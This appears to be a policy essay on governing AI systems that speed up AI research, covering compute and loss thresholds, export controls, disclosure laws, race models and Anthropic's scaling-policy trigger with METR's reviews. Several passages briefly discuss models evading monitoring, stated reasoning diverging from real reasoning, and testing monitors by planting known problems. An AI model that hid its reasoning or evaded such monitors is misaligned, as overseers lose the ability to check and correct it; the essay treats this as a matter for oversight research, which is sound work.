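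This also affects international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which discusses Anthropic's figures, raises the concern that unmonitored computing power may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. That correction is fair, and a high threshold may still cover the strongest model at a given time, but it is much less likely to cover a model that matches it a year later using less computing power.

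One alternative is to measure the model itself. Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit accounts for better algorithms in initial training.

However, a loss limit misses capability gained through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement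 learning, where the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater.

Loss is easy to manipulate too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, which would worsen its loss without making it much less useful. They still think a loss limit would be better than no limit.

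Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but most can be measured only once the model exists. Compute is still useful for deciding which training runs deserve attention, and capability tests are better for deciding what the developer is allowed to do next.

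Compute rules could also limit research instead of single training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Tadepalli likewise concludes that the importance of experiment compute is a reason for rules that restrict it.

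The effect of a cap depends on why progress is accelerating. If a company cut this share from 64%, the figure in Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, to 15% and kept its labour unchanged, the effect on software progress would depend on the exponent given to experiment compute. With an exponent of 0.45, as in the formula Tadepalli uses, progress would fall to about 52% of its former speed. With an exponent of 0.2, it would fall only to about 75%. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the actual slowdown could be greater. A compute bottleneck would therefore make self-sustaining acceleration less likely but this rule more effective.

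### Policies that survive most answers

Chip export controls limit a rival's computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends them to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres.

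Better algorithms weaken export controls in the same way as they weaken thresholds. At sixfold gains a year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power could reproduce today's best model in about 15 months if it had the algorithms. The controls therefore mainly delay competitors rather than stop them. A year's lead could be decisive if progress is about to accelerate, but if progress is slow, the lead matters much less, and lost sales and the incentive for China to build its own chips could outweigh it. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety, a position that makes most sense for someone who expects rapid progress.

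Policy for displaced workers depends most on the reasoning question. If AI remains much better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, retraining a programmer to manage projects or deal with clients could be worth the money. If AI will soon do those jobs too, income support would be a better use of it. Faster progress would make either kind of help more urgent.

None of the three answers would be a good reason to oppose reporting and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier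 developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These duties cost far less than a pause, and they produce evidence that policymakers need for other decisions.

Faster AI progress would affect whether annual audits are frequent enough. At the growth rate METR reported in November, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold between audits. An auditor could approve a company's safeguards in January, and by December the company could have a very different system.

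Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a resilient society's hospitals can keep working during a cyberattack. They also urge institutional reform, and expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point, in a passage quoted by Conitzer, that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

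Organisations may have to change before AI has much effect on medicine or office work, but a computer attack doesn't have to wait for them. Resilience is worth paying for whichever answer is right, though in some cases it may not be enough. Conitzer distinguishes three possible outcomes if self-improvement takes off. AI might become much better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems. It might act independently in the physical world but still reason in terms people understand. Or its ideas might be entirely beyond human understanding. Better cybersecurity is an obvious way to prepare for the first outcome, but nobody has a comparable plan for the third.

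### Which question is worth most?

One way to rank the questions is to use the earlier choice between a light and a strict rule for AI research. All the numbers here are illustrative. If the chance of acceleration is 34%, as in the tree, the light rule has an expected loss of 34 and the strict rule 13.4, so a government with no further information should choose the strict rule.

- Learning whether acceleration will happen reduces the expected loss to 6.8, so that answer is worth 6.6.
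- Learning whether current methods suffice moves the chance of acceleration to 50% or 10%. At 10% the light rule is slightly better, and the answer is worth 0.4.
- Learning whether AI solves problems by human-like steps moves it to 42% or 26%. The strict rule is better at both, so the answer is worth nothing.

The questions rank differently for a different decision. Suppose a safety team must choose between trusting a model's stated reasoning and checking it independently. Trusting it leads to no loss if the model's thinking is human-like, meaning that its stated reasons match its real ones about as well as an honest colleague's do, and a loss of 40 if it isn't. Checking leads to a loss of 10 either way. At even odds, trusting has an expected loss of 20, so the team should check. If the team could first learn whether the model's thinking is human-like, its expected loss would fall from 10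 to 5, so the answer is worth 5. Neither of the other two answers would make trusting the better choice.

The reasoning question comes first in a decision about displaced workers. Suppose an income-support scheme leads to a loss of 10, while having no scheme leads to a loss of 30 if current methods reach human-level reasoning and no loss if they don't. At the tree's 60% probability that they do, the government should fund the scheme. Learning the answer first would lower the expected loss from 10 to 6.

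| Decision | Value of learning about acceleration | Value of learning about reasoning limits | Value of learning about human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or strict rule for AI research | 6.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Trust or check stated reasoning | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fund or skip income support | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the first decision, the losses depend only on acceleration, so no other answer can be worth more than a complete answer about it. The reasoning answer's value of 0.4 is also sensitive to the assumed 10% chance of acceleration if current methods fall short, which is just below the one-in-nine point at which the better rule changes. The value would fall to zero at 12% and rise to 3.3 at 2%.

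An incomplete answer can change the order of the questions. Suppose a study of acceleration gives the right result 80% of the time. An all-clear would lower the government's estimate only from 34% to 11.4%, still just above the one-in-nine threshold. The government would keep the strict rule whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing, and a complete answer about reasoning limits would be worth more. A study that was right 90% of the time would be worth 3.2. For a government that already leans towards caution, a mediocre study of acceleration may therefore be a waste of money, even though acceleration is the most important question.

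The value of learning whether the model's thinking is human-like depends on what the safety team already believes and on the cost of checking. It rises to 7.5 if the team thinks there is a 75% chance that the thinking is human-like, then falls to 1.5 at 95%, because the team would trust the model anyway. If checks cost 2 instead of 10, the answer is worth only 1 at 50%, and the team may as well check everything.

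A government that faces the first two decisions and can afford to answer only one question should investigate acceleration, because that answer is worth 6.6 and the answer about human-likeness is worth 5. If all the costs in the second decision were 40% higher, the answer about human-likeness would be worth 7 and would come first. Costs could easily rise that much as companies give AI systems more independent work, because there would be more reasoning to check and more harm from trusting it wrongly.

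### When a rival faces the same choice

So far we have considered a government choosing alone. Conitzer asks what happens when two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of $r$ to both players. A player's result also depends on whether the two risks add up or overlap completely, so that a second process adds no danger.

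| Your choice | Rival starts, risks add up | Rival starts, risks overlap | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ | $1-r$ |
| Wait | $-r$ | $-r$ | $0$ |

When the risks add up, starting changes your result by $1-r$ whatever your rival does. At $r = 1/4$, both players start and both gain. At $r = 3/4$, each player still does better by starting, but if both start, each gets $-1/2$ instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma people often have in mind when they describe an AI race. At $r = 3/2$, starting leaves a player worse off whatever the other does, so neither should start.

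Conitzer illustrates overlapping risks with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it down, so a tenant whose neighbour has already lit some might as well enjoy a few too. With $r = 3/2$, starting always gives you $-1/2$. Waiting gives you 0 if your rival waits and $-3/2$ if your rival starts. If $q$ is the chance that your rival starts, you do better by starting when

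$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{r},$$

which is one in three here. Both players would prefer that nobody started, but if each thinks the other is 40% likely to start, both will.

A rival's beliefs about the danger matter too. Suppose you know that $r$ is 3/2, but your rival believes it is 1/2. The rival will start whatever you do, and once you realise this, you should start too. Each of you ends up with $-1/2$, although you would both have waited if your rival had also known the true value of $r$. Convincing your rival could therefore be worth as much as learning the truth yourself, but you can't convince them with evidence you keep secret.

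Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between risks that add up and risks that overlap completely. The model also leaves out any extra loss from falling behind, which is a large part of Amodei's objection to a pause. If a player who waits while the other starts loses another 1, then at $r = 3/2$ each player does best by matching the rival's choice, even when the risks add up. Fear of being left behind therefore makes a player's best choice depend on its beliefs about the rival in more cases.

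*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses another two-player model to examine whether self-interest could favour a moratorium. It lists limitations that also apply here: real players move repeatedly, there are more than two of them, and a player who loses the race may keep trying. The number of players matters a lot when risks overlap. With $r = 3/2$, if five independent rivals are each 10% likely to start, there is a 41% chance that at least one does, which is enough to make starting the better choice.

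Rivalry also undermines Good's result that free evidence never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse. Suppose the risks add up and $r$ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.6. The average is 1.1, so without more evidence both players wait and get 0. If a public study reveals the true value, they still wait at 1.6, but at 0.6 both start and each gets $-0.2$. On average, the study makes both worse off by 0.1. They could avoid this loss by making a binding agreement, before they see the result, to wait.

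## What can governments and companies do before the answers are known?

Rivals commit themselves in advance when they agree, before seeing a study's result, to wait. A single government or company can do something similar by setting a trigger, a measurable condition for taking a stated action. It could also wait for better evidence, or act now on robust policies, which do acceptably well under every plausible answer.

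### Act now, wait or set a trigger?

Some preparation is worthwhile whatever the answers turn out to be. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that one is possible and that preparation should start now. But a policy adopted now that is mild enough to suit every answer may do too little in the worst case, while a strict one would be a burden even if the danger never arrives.

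A government that waits can write better rules. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, appeared in November 2026, too late for anyone who drafted rules for AI research that summer. But evidence of acceleration tends to come late, because a benchmark score reflects research finished months earlier. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a share filing on 2 November. The company had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

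People who disagree about what will happen can still agree on a trigger and on what to do if it goes off. Someone who thinks acceleration is unlikely gives up little by accepting a strict rule that would apply only after clear signs of it. The trigger can fail by going off too late or when nothing is wrong.

The earlier choice between a light and a strict rule for AI research shows how much each failure matters. The illustrative losses are the same as before (100 or 0 for the light rule, 20 or 10 for the strict one), and the chance of acceleration is 34%. In the last four rows, the government keeps the light rule until a signal arrives.

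| Approach | Chance of a timely signal if acceleration is coming | Chance of a false alarm if it isn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the light rule whatever happens | – | – | 34 |
| Adopt the strict rule now | – | – | 13.4 |
| Wait for conclusive evidence | 30% | 0% | 25.8 |
| Trigger that rarely goes off | 60% | 5% | 18.0 |
| Trigger that goes off easily | 90% | 20% | 10.8 |
| Trigger that goes off very easily | 90% | 50% | 12.8 |

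A missed signal causes a loss of 80 units and a false alarm a loss of only 10, so the trigger that avoids nearly all false alarms does worse than adopting the strict rule immediately. When the chance of acceleration is just above one in nine, adopting the strict rule is the right choice, even though it will turn out to be unnecessary nearly eight times out of nine.

False alarms matter more when an unnecessary strict rule causes a larger loss. If that loss were 20 units instead of 10, adopting the rule now would have an expected loss of 20, compared with 12.2 for the trigger with a 20% false-alarm rate. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A trigger with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each quarterly check has a 46% chance of at least one within three years. Officials who have stopped a research programme because of a false alarm may ignore the next alarm.

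### What a year's delay costs

AI systems keep improving while lawmakers debate a rule and companies prepare to follow it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rule that takes $T$ months to apply meets systems whose horizons have grown by a factor of

$$2^{T/3.6}.$$

For a rule that takes a year, the factor is about 10.

Suppose a government decides in December 2026 that any model with a time horizon of 100 hours needs extra safeguards. Public models had reached up to 27 hours in November, so at this rate they would pass 100 hours in about seven months. A rule that takes a year to introduce would arrive five months late, when horizons were about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. To be on time, the government would have had to start work on the rule when horizons were about 10 hours.

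If the government had written the rule beforehand and could apply it within a month, it could safely wait until horizons reached 82 hours. But it would also need time to measure them, and horizons would grow by about 60% during an assessment as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

The growth rate could also change. *METR Time Horizons* mentions METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would take 13 months to go from 27 hours to 100, and the year-long process would finish just in time. A trigger works better under this uncertainty than a fixed starting date because it depends on what the systems can do.

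### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tried to write a trigger for AI-driven acceleration. It appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July, the company's threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

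- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

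Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

In the first ten days of November 2026, there were five public statements about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

| Date | Statement | What it covered | Conclusion |
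|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic's share filing | The company's progress | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August risk report | Models that Anthropic had on 15 July | They had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | Progress over the year to October | Anthropic seems to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | One model | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
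| 10 November | Anthropic's next share filing | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Met |

The statements conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra relied on METR's assessment of progress up to October, while METR's review covered models that were nearly four months old by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the models it reviewed posed a low risk of catastrophe, so crossing the threshold is an early warning and doesn't mean disaster is close.

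Anthropic based its final decision on what it expected, which the policy allows. This is sensible because a trigger that required a full year of measured acceleration would go off at least a year late.

Meeting the threshold has fairly mild consequences. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour, test alignment more thoroughly, and have at least one independent outside party review its risk reports. It had already started or finished some of this work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by 6 October the company had an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and had compared the system's findings with those of outside participants in its bug bounties.

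This plan does not require Anthropic to slow down. The policy does commit it to delaying development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic limits the commitment this way because it worries that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, but it means that the trigger mostly leads to precautions and disclosure. A government that wanted the trigger to lead to a slowdown would have to require one by law or through an agreement between companies.

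### Why the threshold was hard to apply

Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold twice in the five months after February. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year. This could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified AI progress. The July version added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admits in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording was still the latest when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

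Even the July wording gives no number for the baseline. Suppose a capability index now rises by 28 points a year, and two equally reasonable analyses of older models give baselines of 16 and 13 points a year. Progress is 1.75 times as fast as the first baseline, which does not meet the threshold, but 2.15 times as fast as the second, which does. METR's estimates for Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method alone could decide whether the threshold is met.

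The July change also leaves a gap. Toner and colleagues describe two dangers of automated AI research, that people may lose the ability to understand and control it and that they may have less time to respond to its results. A threshold for acceleration mainly addresses the second. If AI did 90% of a company's research but the overall pace stayed constant, people might understand very little of the work without the company meeting either version of the threshold.

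The policy handles disputes about causes better, because its test is only whether a substantial contribution from AI is plausible. Tadepalli's calculation attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI labour, but even that share could count as substantial. The policy lists extra computing power as a rival explanation, so it is less clear how to treat computing power that a company buys because of AI.

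Private data make the result hard to check. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa, the company added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The decision in November is even harder to examine, because the evidence that METR saw but could not describe includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

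The people who judge whether the threshold has been met have a stake in the answer. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share filing that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI. This gives Anthropic a reason to avoid any finding that might restrict such work. But Anthropic is about to sell shares and might also want to tell investors that its research is speeding up, so outsiders can't tell which way its judgment is biased.

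The decision appeared in a share filing, where companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but Zinner found no announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This is only one case, but it suggests that a legal duty to disclose may work better than a voluntary promise.

### What outside reviewers can and can't fix

METR has already shown that an outside reviewer can catch a company's mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked that AI could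 greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

The terms of a review affect how much outsiders can learn from it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more cautiously. METR had the right to disclose redactions in its later review of automated research, which was a clear improvement.

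Nobody outside Anthropic was responsible for deciding whether it had met the threshold. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release but stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic itself suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

A better trigger would specify the index, baseline models and formula before the results come in, and give the decision to someone with no financial interest in it. It would also specify what happens if the company withholds the data. Treating missing data as a crossed threshold would give companies a reason to share their data.

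Several triggers could work better than one. A government might require monthly reports when progress reaches 1.3 times the baseline, an outside audit at 1.6 times, and limits on research at twice the baseline. A false alarm at the lowest level would lead only to some paperwork. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible.

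### Which evidence is worth collecting?

More data may not settle disagreements about how far and how fast AI research will be automated. At the CSET workshop, participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards highly automated research and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that the camps may interpret new data differently, because each makes its own assumptions about how AI research works. For example, an employee of a leading company had used internal AI tools to create around a thousand training environments for future models. Some people would see this as the start of a feedback loop, while others would compare it to earlier improvements in software, such as spreadsheets.

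An observation can help decide between the two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone gives each view a 50% chance, and AI then takes over most of the coding at a company. If this had a 90% chance under the rapid view and an 80% chance under the slower view, the probability of the rapid view should rise only to 53%. If the chance under the slower view had been 30%, the probability should rise to 75%. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference is a reason to ask both camps for their predictions before collecting the data.

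Toner and colleagues group the indicators into measures of general capability, benchmarks for AI research, and signs from inside AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's November primer adds monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a system is doing.

| Indicator | What it would show | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores, including unreleased models | Whether progress is speeding up | Evaluators for public models, developers for the rest | Tests run out of hard tasks, and developers can train for them |
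| Scores on AI research tasks | Which parts of the research AI can do | Evaluators and developers | Most tasks have a clear score and a problem that someone else chose |
| Code added per person | How much engineering AI has taken over | Developers | Extra code may add little to research |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they work | Developers | Small samples, poor questions and overestimates |
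| Research labour and experiment compute | What is causing a speed-up | Developers, and cloud providers in part | Companies can classify the same work differently |
| Monitorability | Whether people can still oversee the systems | Developers, and evaluators with access | Readable reasoning may differ from what happens inside the model |

Capability tests are the easiest of these to compare over time, but it is hard to keep them difficult enough for new models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. On a more open-ended research task, METR saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, a weakness that a score from the software tasks alone would have missed.

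The amount of code is the least useful measure, partly because both camps expect it to rise. Surveys are cheap and can reveal problems that no benchmark covers, but they need larger samples and more detailed answers, as METR recommended when it reviewed Anthropic's February report.

Falling monitorability would be a useful early warning because it could appear before AI progress speeds up. But it is hard to interpret, because when evaluators find nothing suspicious, the model may be safe or its reasoning may no longer be visible. Evaluators should therefore regularly plant known problems and measure how many the monitors detect.

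The most useful figures to collect are how much labour and experiment compute each developer uses, and dated scores for its unreleased models. If progress kept speeding up while experiment compute stayed flat, people who expect a plateau would struggle to explain it. If progress sped up only when experiment compute increased, the case for self-sustaining acceleration would be weaker. These figures would also narrow the dispute about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, which now depends largely on guesses about how much experiment compute the company added.

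Only the companies hold most of this information. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks. Toner and colleagues found in January that outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and that the first transparency laws did not focus on automated AI research.

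Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because rivals could use them to speed up their own research. But a regulator doesn't need to know how an algorithm works to track its effects. A company could report that the compute it uses for experiments had grown 2.5-fold in a year without revealing the total or what the experiments tested. An auditor with full access could confirm the figure.
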